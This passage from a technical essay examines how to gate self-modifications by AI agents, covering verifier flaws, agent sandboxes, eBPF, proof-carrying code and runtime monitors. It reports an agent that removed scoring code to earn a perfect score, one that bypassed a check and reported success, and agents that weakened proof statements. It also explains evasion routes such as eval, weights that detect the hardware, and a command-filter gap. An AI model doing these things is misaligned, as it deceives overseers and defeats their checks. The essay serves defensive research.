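A low-rank update can still be large, because the two thin matrices can contain numbers of any size. A gate that relies on low-rank updates therefore also needs a limit on their size.

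Together, the restrictions suit routine maintenance better than major improvement. A gate could let a system adapt its final layer to new data every day with a useful guarantee about an old task. A proposal to retrain all the layers or adopt a new architecture would fall outside the region, and the gate would return "don't know".

### Verified networks that fail on real computers

Most of the calculations above treat weights and outputs as exact numbers. Real networks use floating-point arithmetic, in which the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms:

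```
s = 100000000 + 1 - 100000000
```

The exact value of 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1. A computer working from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0, because near 100 million it can store only multiples of 8. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 1. A network with very large weights could contain a unit that computes this sum, and later layers could use the result to switch between two kinds of behaviour. A verifier might then prove that one behaviour is safe while the deployed network shows the other.

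Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ignoring rounding leads to false proofs. They found inputs that violated a verifier's guarantees for an ordinary trained network, and built networks that made another verifier give wrong results. A verifier can allow for its own rounding, as Astrée does by rounding its bounds outwards. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that this is not enough. Bounds that are correct for the exact output may still exclude what the deployed network computes, because the hardware may perform the operations in a different order or at a different precision. They built networks that detect the order or precision in use and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

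Accidental rounding errors usually matter only when an output lies very close to a limit. VNN-COMP handles these cases by running each counterexample on one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that works only if the organisers allow an error of 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the software version makes the contest's results reproducible but does not show what other software or hardware would compute.

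Deliberate exploitation is a greater risk for a gate, because the system that proposes an update also chooses the weights. Limits on the weights help, since they can exclude numbers as large as 100 million. The gate's designers can also add a margin for rounding. For a sum of 1,000 terms, each no larger than 1, the standard bound on the error in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.06, whatever order the terms are added in. That is a large margin for one unit, and it can grow from layer to layer. Fixing the order of operations would allow a tighter bound. But graphics processors are fast partly because they add many numbers in parallel, so a fixed order may slow the network down, and the proof would hold only on hardware and software that use that order.

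## Restricting changes to an agent's code, tools and permissions

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which calls the model, runs tools and determines when to stop. This code resembles flight software far more than the model's weights do, because programmers can read it and analysers can trace it step by step. Most self-rewriting agents change this code rather than the weights.

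### How current agents rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the best-known example and described it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The system, DGM for short, starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. The agent may edit its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and way of working. It cannot change the language model's weights. Each round has five steps:

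1. DGM picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads the log of a task that this agent failed and proposes a general improvement. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the log includes the results of tests hidden from the agent during the task.
3. The agent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
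4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough it attempts about 50 more, and in one experiment the strongest versions attempted 200 in all.
5. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to fix, up from 20% for the original agent. Among other changes, DGM had given itself an editing tool that replaces a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.

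DGM takes its name from the Gödel machine, which must prove that each rewrite is an improvement before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with benchmark tests because, they argue, nobody can prove in practice that most changes help. A new testing tool, for instance, might confuse the model. This difficulty is a good reason not to demand proofs of improvement, but it doesn't apply to narrower properties such as "never writes outside this folder", which don't depend on how well the model uses its tools.

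The 2026 successors can edit more of themselves. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent could rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, and it added a record of past scores and a memory for its own conclusions. In the main experiments, people still set the rules for choosing parent versions and scoring new ones. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases some edits on several runs of an agent, or on another agent's attempt at the same task. Live-SWE-Agent, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, changes its tools while working on a task. Scores have also risen, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system that solved 78.3% of 60 tasks selected from SWE-bench.

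These systems all evaluate a change by trying it out, and a modest number of trials can easily miss a rare fault. If a new version misbehaves on 1% of tasks, it has a 55% chance of behaving well on all of 60 randomly chosen tasks, and a 13% chance with 200. The benchmark also counts only solved tasks, so an agent that fixed the bug but also copied a password file would get full marks.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a related problem when they used DGM to stop a model from inventing tool results. Their scoring code inserted special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and it treated markers in the model's own text as a sign that the model had invented a result. Despite an instruction not to change the markers, one version got a perfect score by removing the code that logged them. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agent, and they saw more of this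 behaviour when the functions were visible. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the final test tasks secret doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores it trains on. Both teams ran their agents in isolated sandboxes with time limits to reduce the damage a bad version could do.

### Allowing the model to return anything

An analyst can prove properties of an agent without predicting what its language model will do, by treating the model's answers as an input that could be anything. Flight-software engineers treat sensors similarly, but they declare a range for each one. The proof then concerns only the ordinary code that receives the model's answers.

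Suppose that an agent buys office supplies and may spend at most 500 dollars in total. The model proposes each payment as a whole number of dollars:

```
total = 0
loop forever:
    amount = ask_model()
    if amount >= 0 and total + amount <= 500:
        pay(amount)
        total = total + amount
```

The invariant is that `total` equals the sum of all payments so far and lies between 0 and 500. This is true at the start. If a proposed amount fails the check, nothing changes. If it passes, the new total is `total + amount`, which is at most 500 because of the check and no lower than the old total because `amount` is not negative. The limit therefore holds whatever the model returns, even if someone has tricked it into helping a thief.

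Both halves of the check are necessary. Without `amount >= 0`, the model could return −1,000, which would lower `total` to −1,000, and then spend 1,500. The analyser also needs an abstract domain that can record the inequality `total + amount <= 500`. With only a separate range for each variable, it could establish only that `total` and `amount` each lie between 0 and 500, so their sum might reach 1,000.

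Now suppose the agent proposes a patch that moves the check after the payment:

```
    amount = ask_model()
    pay(amount)
    total = total + amount
    if total > 500:
        stop()
```

At the call to `pay`, `amount` can now be any whole number, so the analyser raises an alarm. The alarm is real, because a model that returned 10,000 in the first round would spend the money before the check ran. A test suite might well miss this error, since a model that makes only small purchases would pass every test.

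Another patch might let the agent pay in cents by reading the amount as a floating-point number, and rewrite the check at the same time:

```
    if amount < 0 or total + amount > 500:
        refuse()
    else:
        pay(amount)
        total = total + amount
```

For ordinary numbers, this check rejects exactly the same amounts as the original. But floating-point arithmetic includes a value called "not a number", and comparing it with anything using `<` or `>` gives false. If the model returns the text "nan", Python converts it to this value, neither condition is true, and the program calls `pay`. `total` then also becomes "not a number", and from then on the program accepts any amount that isn't negative. A reviewer could easily miss this case, but a sound analyser that allows for every floating-point value must cover it.

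As with the masked models described earlier, changes to the prompt or the weights need no new proof. A gate could analyse only the patches to the code and let the agent rewrite its instructions or replace the model. Certified regions of weights, by contrast, allow only limited changes. However, the proof gives a weaker guarantee, because it does not cover what the agent buys, and an agent can do harm while staying within its budget.

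The method works only if every route from the model to the outside world passes through code that the gate has analysed. An agent with a general shell tool, like those in DGM, fails this condition because the model could write and run its own payment program. Blocking commands by their text is unreliable. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a fault that appeared in Anthropic's Claude Code in March 2026, in which the program checked only the first part of a command joined by `&&` against its list of forbidden commands. Even a correct filter can miss a short Python program that opens a forbidden file. A designer who wants a proof would therefore replace the shell with a fixed set of tools.

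### The Linux kernel's gate

Linux already has a way to analyse new code before it joins a running system. Its eBPF mechanism lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as directing network traffic. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine, so the eBPF verifier analyses each program when a user loads it. *Keel* (2026) says the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and finishes on every input. The kernel then translates an approved program into machine code and attaches it.

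*SafeBPF* (2024) explains that the verifier works in two passes. In the first, it follows the program's possible paths and rejects unbounded loops, instructions that can never run and jumps outside the program. It also rejects programs of more than 4,096 instructions from ordinary users, or more than a million from privileged ones. In the second pass, it simulates the program while tracking what each register (a small storage slot in the processor) may contain. For example, if a program adds two memory addresses, the verifier marks the result as a plain number and rejects any later attempt to use it as an address.

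The verifier mostly tracks facts about each value separately, so it has the same difficulty as an analyser that tracks only the ranges of `total` and `amount`, and it rejects some safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers of three eBPF projects made to get safe programs past the verifier. In 27 of them, the developers broke up a program that had exceeded the verifier's internal limits. The developers of one cache had to split it into seven programs. Many programs also pass only when compiled with a particular optimisation setting, because the verifier is designed for the code that this setting produces.

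An AI system can do some of this rewriting, though not always easily, partly because the verifier's error message marks where the analysis stopped, which may be far from where the program lost the fact it needed. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) presents a tool that finds where the fact was lost. With this tool, a language model repaired about half of the rejected programs (38 of 75) at the first attempt, compared with 22 without it. A gate for self-modifications would benefit from the same kind of feedback. In other projects, the program's author supplies a missing proof to the kernel.

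The verifier can also make the more dangerous mistake of approving an unsafe program. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes several ways this can happen. To save time, the verifier stops checking a path when the path reaches a state that seems to be covered by one it has already checked. If the comparison is wrong, an unsafe path goes unexamined. The verifier may also lack a rule that some part of the kernel depends on. Its code is large and changes with every kernel release, so developers must keep re-establishing that it is correct. Nine of the 72 changes in the Rex study dealt with verifier bugs, although the programs in that study were safe.

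eBPF therefore gives a more realistic picture of a gate for AI-written code than Astrée does. Astrée's users had time to tune the analyser to each program and examine the remaining alarms. The kernel has to judge programs from many authors as they arrive, and pressure to accept more of them makes the verifier more complicated.

### Small languages and limited permissions

Since 2025, researchers have built similar restrictions for AI agents, mainly to stop prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in an email, a web page or other data. A proof that holds for any answer the model could give still holds when an attacker influences that answer.

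Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), uses separate models to plan and to read untrusted text. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a small subset of Python that excludes arbitrary `while` loops and does not let the agent define its own functions. The model that reads untrusted text has no tools and can only return values such as an email address. CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and applies a policy before every tool call.

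CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds an analysis of the whole plan before any tool runs. If a security agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL would discover a missing approval only at the disconnection step, perhaps after many expensive calls to the model. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. It over-approximates loops by allowing each one to stop or continue after any pass, so it may block a safe plan. If it finds a path that breaks the rule, it sends a description of that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan.

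Analysing the plan in advance can also catch leaks that labels miss at run time. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show that CaMeL misses a leak of this kind:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 10000:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("rich")
```

The program sends the email exactly when the secret balance is above 10,000. In that case it skips the line `rich = False`. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. A static analysis examines both branches and can mark `rich` as secret whichever branch runs.

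Other systems use a type checker, the part of a compiler that checks whether each function receives and returns the kinds of values it declares. ELBA, by Zhou and colleagues, requires both the agent's generated code and the developer's surrounding code to be in Haskell. In one example, an agent may add entries to a bibliography only if they come from a particular database. The function that writes to the bibliography file accepts only values of type `Trusted`, and only the database lookup can create them. If the agent invents an entry or calls the ordinary file-writing function, its program fails to compile. The agent can also start sub-agents, and the type checker ensures they never have more permissions than the agent does.

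*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, which controls an agent's permissions through capabilities. A capability is a value that a program must hold to perform some action, such as reading files in one folder. Code can pass a capability on but cannot forge one. The Scala compiler works out which capabilities each function might use. This is an over-approximation, since the function need not use them all. TACIT keeps secret data in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no capabilities, so an agent can count the words in a secret document but cannot send the document anywhere. To make this reliable, TACIT bans language features that would let a program evade its declared types.

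A gate could run the same type checkers on patches, but it would also have to protect the declarations that express the policy. If a patch changed the bibliography function to accept any text, the program would still compile, but the restriction would be gone. The gate should treat a change to such a declaration as a request for more permissions, which a person could approve or refuse.

Organisations usually write their policies in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into rules a program can enforce. *NOMOS* (2026) has a language model do the translation, then checks the resulting rules for certain structural defects. The share of state-changing tool calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in one set of tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in another. The checks cannot ensure that the model has translated every sentence of the policy correctly.

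### How many tasks restricted agents complete

The table compares restricted agents with less restricted versions. AgentDojo simulates office and banking tasks with prompt injections, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. The CaMeL figures are from new runs by Garby and colleagues. In those runs, the less restricted version kept the two-model design but had no policy checks.

| System and model | Tasks | Less restricted version | Restricted version |
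|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | AgentDojo, banking | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| ELBA, four models | AgentDojo, Slack, under simulated attack | 67–76% | 40–48% |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

Writing in a restricted language seems to have little effect on an agent's performance. In the TACIT comparison, the same model wrote typed Scala programs instead of making ordinary tool calls, and its results hardly changed. The large losses for CaMeL and ELBA came from information-flow policies. For example, paying a bill may require the agent to take the recipient's account number from an untrusted file, which a strict policy forbids. The results also depend on the model. Odersky and colleagues cite published figures for CaMeL that range from 1.4% of travel tasks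 with one model to 81.4% of workspace tasks with another.

The attacks on ELBA directly tested the assumption that a model may return anything. Current models resisted AgentDojo's injections even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a complete takeover by replacing a sub-agent's whole prompt with any text it received that contained an injection. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded in 2,940 runs with policies.

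Garby and colleagues reduced the loss by allowing exceptions. Their agent, Randori, can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable for the task before it reads any outside data. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. With Qwen3.7-plus it also completed 75%, but this fell to 62.5% when the researchers removed the exceptions. Each percentage comes from only 48 runs, so small differences mean little. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to pay whatever a file requested and the attacker had replaced the file.

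### Programs that load or rewrite code

The proof for the purchasing agent would collapse if a patch added this line:

```
eval(ask_model())
```

`eval` runs text as code. If the model can return any text, the line could call `pay(10000)` or set `total` back to 0. A sound analyser must therefore treat the line as able to do anything the program has permission to do, and it will raise alarms about almost every property. Loading a code file chosen during the run causes the same problem, as does reflection, which lets a program look up functions by name and call them.

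Most practical analysers ignore such features. In their manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) proposed calling an analyser "soundy" if it covers all possible behaviours of most language features but deliberately leaves out some behaviours of a few difficult ones. It might assume, for example, that `eval` does nothing unless it can work out in advance the text that `eval` will run. They knew of no realistic whole-program analyser without such omissions, and they asked researchers to state them openly. Astrée doesn't contradict this, because it rejects C programs outside its family instead of ignoring the difficult parts.

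Soundy tools are useful for finding bugs, since a tool that misses some bugs may still find many others, but they are risky as gates. An agent could get a forbidden action approved by putting it inside an `eval`. Even an agent that wasn't trying to do this might learn to use `eval` more often if the gate approved those patches more readily. A gate should instead reject code that uses features the analysis ignores, such as `eval`, which requires a suitable language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even CaMeL's subset of Python still has features that make static analysis difficult, and recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops.

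Banning `eval` does not prevent self-modification. DGM writes each change into a copy of its files and then starts the new version, so a gate can analyse the complete new program before it runs. Agents that change while running, as Gödel Agent does by replacing its own functions in memory, are harder to check. A designer would have to make such an agent pause and submit each new piece of code to the gate.

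In LACUNA (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes code during a run, and the Scala compiler checks that code against the surrounding program before any of it runs. The surrounding program specifies the type of result it needs. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance stays at 100. Python's `exec`, which runs code one statement at a time, would have subtracted the 50 before the error appeared. On one set of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code the model wrote. On τ²-bench, LACUNA solved 76% of 392 tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent.

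Machine code can change itself more directly, because its instructions are numbers in memory that a program can overwrite. An analyser then has to track which instructions each memory location might contain. If it cannot determine where a write goes, almost any instruction might come next. Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg showed in 2007 that people can still prove properties of such programs, using a logic that treats instructions as ordinary data. In 2014 Sandrine Blazy, Vincent Laporte and David Pichardie built an analyser that found some of these proofs automatically, and used Coq to prove the analyser correct. They tried it on several of the small programs from the 2007 work. An agent's code has little need to overwrite its own instructions, so a gate can require the operating system to make the code read-only while it runs.

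## What to do when the analyser cannot decide

When a gate returns "don't know", its owners can refine the analysis, ask for a version of the change with a run-time check, demand a proof, run the change under a monitor, or refuse it. Options earlier in this list generally take more specialist work per change.

### Refining the analysis

Airbus engineers removed every alarm from a flight-control program of about 200,000 lines. Each complete analysis took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. The engineers traced alarms backwards through the program until they found where a range had suddenly become far too wide. They then copied the surrounding code into a small test program, which Astrée could analyse much faster, and looked for a setting that removed the alarm in the test program.

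Delmas and Souyris traced one group of overflow alarms to code called SYNC. Its input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, but Astrée computed an output range some 200 times as wide. The program passed this output through SYNC again, and the range grew until it covered every number the variable could hold. No existing setting helped, so they sent a small example to Astrée's developers, who found that the analyser was widening its ranges too often for this code. The developers added an option to widen half as often, which left 327 alarms.

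Many of these came from a function that estimates values between the entries of a table. A simplified version looks like this:

```
# c is the table [0, 10, 25, 45], and i is 0, 1 or 2
j = i + 1
slope = rise / (c[j] - c[i])
```

Here `c[j]` lies in [10, 45] and `c[i]` in [0, 25], so interval arithmetic puts the difference in [−15, 45] and the analyser raises an alarm. But the two entries are always neighbours, so the difference can only be 10, 15 or 20. The engineers added a directive that made Astrée analyse this passage separately for each value of the index. This removed the alarms in the function and many later ones that depended on its results, leaving 11.

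Some of the 11 were real. Souyris and Delmas describe a line that adds two constants and stores the result, 3,090,427,953, in a variable that can hold at most 2,147,483,647. The C standard leaves the outcome to each compiler. Most compilers do what the programmer probably intended, and writing one constant differently avoids the problem. Another alarm concerned code of this form:

```
if a < 25 or b < 25:
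    s = 9216
else:
    s = 460800 / (a + b)
```

The division can fail even after the test passes, because `a` and `b` are hardware inputs that can change between one read and the next. The test may read two large values, and the division may then read two zeros. Copying each input into an ordinary variable before the test would prevent this. Few test suites would catch the fault, because the inputs have to change between the test and the division.

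A single remaining alarm matters because it can hide others. After an alarm, Astrée continues only with the runs in which the error did not happen. If `y = 1/x` might divide by zero, Astrée raises an alarm there and then treats `x` as non-zero, so it raises no alarm at a later `z = 1/x`. A gate therefore cannot approve a change just because it has only one or two alarms.

This work would be hard to repeat for thousands of proposals a day. Suppose a gate receives 2,000 proposals a day and returns "don't know" for 5% of them. If each of those 100 takes a specialist half a day, the gate needs 50 specialists. The tuning may not last either. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program can make the analyser too imprecise again, and that the supplier may then have to adapt the analyser.

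An AI system could do much of the tuning, as long as the gate distinguishes hints from declared facts. The directive to split the analysis by table index is a hint, and a bad hint can waste time but cannot make Astrée miss an error. The Airbus engineers also gave Astrée some facts that it did not check, for example that the sine function returns a value between −1 and 1. If a proposer declared a range of 0 to 1 instead, Astrée could miss real errors. A gate could therefore let proposers add any hints, while people control the declared facts. A new option like the one for SYNC changes the analyser itself, so this rule does not cover it.

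### Adding a run-time check

A proposer can often make a change provable by adding a few instructions. The divisor `x*x - x + 1` caused a false alarm earlier because interval arithmetic gave it a range of −9 to 101. This version passes:

```
d = x*x - x + 1
if d < 1:
    d = 1
y = 100 / d
```

After the check, `d` lies between 1 and 101, so the division is safe. For whole numbers, the actual value is never below 1, so the check adds one comparison but never changes the result.

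If the alarm had been real, the same check would have replaced a division by zero with a division by 1. That prevents the run-time error, but the answer might be badly wrong. The proposer has to choose a replacement value that the rest of the program can tolerate, or switch to some other safe action. The program should also record every time the check takes effect, because a check added for a false alarm never takes effect, so a single record shows that the alarm was real.

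Run-time checks are particularly useful for properties that are hard to prove from a program's text. *Rex* lets people write Linux kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust and leaves termination and stack safety to a small run-time system. Nobody has to prove that an extension finishes, because the run-time system can stop one that runs too long.

Like the monitors described earlier, a check can enforce a range or a budget but not a rule about information flow. It also needs an acceptable alternative to the forbidden action. For an agent making a payment, that alternative can be to decline, but an aircraft's controls must always produce some command.

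### Asking the proposer for a proof

Proof-carrying code moves the hard work from the gate to the proposer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, designed it for operating systems that run code from untrusted users. It works as follows:

1. The operating system's designer publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, such that the program is safe if the statement is true.
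2. The user applies this procedure to the program, proves the resulting statement, and sends the program and the proof together.
3. The operating system computes the statement again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement.
4. If so, the program runs without further safety checks.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each user's entry has a tag and a data word. The user's code may always read the tag but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Consider this program:

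```
if tag != 0:
    data = data + 1
```

The statement to prove is "if the tag is not zero, the program may write to the data", which is the kernel's own rule. Without the `if` in the program, the statement would be "the program may write to the data", which does not follow from the rule, so no valid proof exists. If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way, the check fails unless the altered program is also provably safe.

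Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network messages. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than versions that relied on run-time checks. The filters had no loops, and a tool generated all the proofs automatically. For harder programs, they expected finding the proofs to be the main obstacle. They suggested adding run-time checks where a proof was too difficult, although their examples never needed any.

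Checking a proof is easier than finding one because the checker does not have to search. Brown, Delseny and colleagues make this point for aviation in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, where they write that constructing a proof can be difficult or impossible but checking a finished one is usually trivial. For a loop, the hard part is often finding the invariant. If the proposer supplies it, the checker only has to confirm that it holds and that it rules out the error. For example, Astrée's designers needed control theory to discover that an ellipse would bound a filter's output, but confirming that a given ellipse works takes some algebra.

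Cousot and colleagues prove a general version of this difference between their analysers, which must find an assertion, and their verifiers, which only have to confirm one. If the set of possible assertions is finite, trying every assertion and returning the strongest one the verifier proves gives an analyser as powerful as the verifier. This requires a few reasonable conditions, such as that a verifier which proves two assertions also proves their combination, if the set contains it.

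No general method of this kind exists when there are infinitely many assertions. The proof uses the assertion "halts on input 0 within n steps" for each number n, plus one assertion that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of these by running the program for n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the exact number of steps for every program that halts and the always-true assertion for every program that does not, which would solve the halting problem.

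The difference matters in practice even for finite sets, because they can be enormous. A single 32-bit variable has about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible ranges. However, the result does not make the proposer's task easier, since somebody still has to find the assertion. The proposer may find it more easily because it wrote the code and may be able to explain why it works.

### Proofs for the Linux kernel

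Researchers have revived the idea to deal with safe programs that the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier rejects. *Keel* gives an example in which a program writes two records into a buffer of 800 bytes:

```
n = write_first(start=0, limit=800)
write_second(start=n, limit=800 - n)
```

If the first record takes up n bytes, the second starts at byte n and can be at most 800 − n bytes long, so it ends by byte 800. But the kernel's verifier keeps separate ranges for the second record's start and length, both from 0 to 800. Adding the two maximums puts the record's possible end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

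*bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to the kernel's developers, lets the verifier request a proof when it cannot rule out an error. The verifier sends the exact condition under which the error would happen to a program outside the kernel, where a solver tries to prove that the condition can never hold. The kernel checks the proof and, if it is valid, continues its analysis with the new fact. The proof for the buffer has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

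With such proofs, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had rejected before. The kernel does not have to trust the solvers, which contain more than 500,000 lines of code, because it verifies their proofs with a checker of only about 5,000 lines. The largest proof was 8.4 megabytes, and checking the largest ones took less than about 3 seconds.

The result can then be trusted only if the checker is correct, and this checker had serious faults. *Keel* reports 13 bugs found while trying to prove it correct. The checker never checked some proof steps. One of its rules simplified comparisons between products in a way that is valid for ordinary whole numbers but not for a computer's fixed-size ones. With signed 8-bit numbers, for example, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128, so multiplying two positive numbers gives a negative one. *Keel* gives a 13-step "proof" based on this rule that the checker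 accepted for any condition, which would let an unsafe program pass a safety check.

The replacement checker comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the error condition is impossible. It also limits its running time and memory in proportion to the size of the input, so nobody can stall the kernel by submitting a certificate designed to take forever to check. Inside the kernel, 98.6% of the certificates took about 12 to 13 microseconds to check. The guarantee still depends on the kernel's verifier producing the right condition.

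Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, goes further and proposes moving the whole search for invariants out of the kernel. An early prototype handles some programs with loops and seems to do especially well on larger programs, where the existing verifier has to explore many paths. One of the main open problems is writing the safety policy, which must cover every kernel function a program may call and be updated as the kernel changes. A gate for an AI agent would have the same difficulty whenever someone gave the agent a new tool.

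### Proofs written by AI systems

Proof-carrying code is much more attractive if an AI system can write the proof as well as the code. Until recently, proving that a large program met a detailed specification took people years. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 10,000 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify a different kernel, xv6, in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 for each line of code. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proof, so the two researchers did not have to read it. They still had to plan the work, design the intermediate specifications, and write instructions for the agents that totalled about three times the length of their paper. They also found 11 bugs in xv6,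 which was not designed with verification in mind.

*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of F*, a programming language with support for proofs, reports another large result. Agents wrote a verified garbage collector for the language OCaml. A garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer needs. The code and proof total more than 100,000 lines, and the collector can replace the existing one in one version of OCaml.

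Smaller proofs have become cheap. The agent in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) proved 89.2% of the problems in NTP4VC-Pearl, a collection of proof tasks from program verification. It also solved all 244 mathematics problems in miniF2F, at an average cost of $0.17 each. That cost is only a rough guide for software proofs, which can be far longer. General programming tools can also do this work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives whole lemmas to Claude Code and lets it write the complete proofs.

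*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that agents reduced the cost of this level of assurance by a factor of about 20 to 40 for a collection of security programs. Some faults remained, though, because the proofs did not cover them. One encoder was correct for only one of its settings. In another case, the agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

Writing the specification remains much harder to automate. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software bugs. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were wrong for some input. When the researchers gave the model a correct formal specification, it fixed 95.1% of the bugs, up from 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit. Most of the faulty ones covered only part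 of the required behaviour.

In one of the bugs, a plotting program cut off part of a graph because it miscalculated the bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses all the points. If the specification required only that every point lie inside the box, a program could satisfy it by always returning an enormous box. The correct specification also requires each side of the box to touch a point.

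An agent may also change what it has to prove to make the proof easier. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that agents tended to weaken statements or add unsound assumptions if this made the proof pass, so people had to audit the statements.

A gate can prevent much of this by computing the statement to be proved itself, as Necula and Lee's design does. It should also reject any proof that adds its own assumptions or uses a command that skips a step, such as Lean's `sorry`. This works best for properties that stay the same from one change to the next, such as memory safety or a spending limit, because people need to write the specification only once. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the same approach to commitments between AI agents, where any model may write a proof but only correct proofs pass.

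### Running the change under a monitor

A gate can let a useful change run even when nobody can prove anything about how it works, provided a simpler, verified system can take over in time. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement for control software in the 1990s and called it the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller that needs no verification, a simple verified controller, and a switch that chooses between them.

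Take a vehicle driving straight towards a wall. The advanced controller chooses its speed, and the verified controller does nothing but brake:

```
every 0.1 seconds:
    command = advanced_controller(distance, speed)
    if room_to_stop_after_next_tick(distance, speed):
        apply(command)
    else:
        apply(full_brakes)
```

If braking slows the vehicle by b metres per second every second, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v. At 20 metres per second with b = 5, that is 40 metres. But switching only when the wall is 40 metres away may be too late, because the advanced controller keeps control until the next tick and might accelerate in the meantime.

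If the vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second and can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second every second, then in 0.1 seconds it could travel 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second. It would need another 40.80 metres to stop from that speed, so the switch must apply the brakes whenever the wall is less than 42.81 metres away. This holds whatever the advanced controller does, so replacing that controller requires no new proof.

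Engineers have to prove four things about such a switch:

- There is a set of recoverable states from which the verified controller always keeps the system safe. Here these are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b).
- If the switch leaves the advanced controller in charge, the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next tick, even if that controller does the worst thing it can.
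- The switch and the verified controller always run on time. The advanced controller must not be able to use up their processor time, overwrite their memory or send commands directly to the machinery.
- The margins allow for errors in the measurements. If the distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the switch must act half a metre earlier.

Together these give the invariant that the system is in a recoverable state at every tick. For a more complicated machine, finding the set of recoverable states is often the hardest part. If the verified controller is linear, engineers can use a quadratic function and an elliptical region, like those that bound the output of a digital filter.

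NASA tested a related arrangement in the 2000s on a modified F-15 fighter. Neural networks adjusted the aircraft's controls during flight to compensate for simulated damage, such as a jammed tail surface. A limiter let the networks' commands drift slowly but not jump, and monitors could turn the networks off and return the aircraft to its conventional controls. NASA also restricted the flight conditions for these tests.

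With a simulated tail failure, adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response when the pilot raised or lowered its nose. But the aircraft also tended to rock from side to side as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. A monitor can limit the harm from a bad change, but people still need trials to find out whether a change is an improvement.

The previous version of an AI system's software is an obvious fallback for a new one, but it may not be able to take over from every state. For example, it may be unable to read a database that the new version has rewritten in a different format. The gate's owners would have to prove that the old version can read whatever the new one leaves behind, or keep a copy of the earlier data. Neither measure can undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email or a payment, so those actions need a check before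 they happen.

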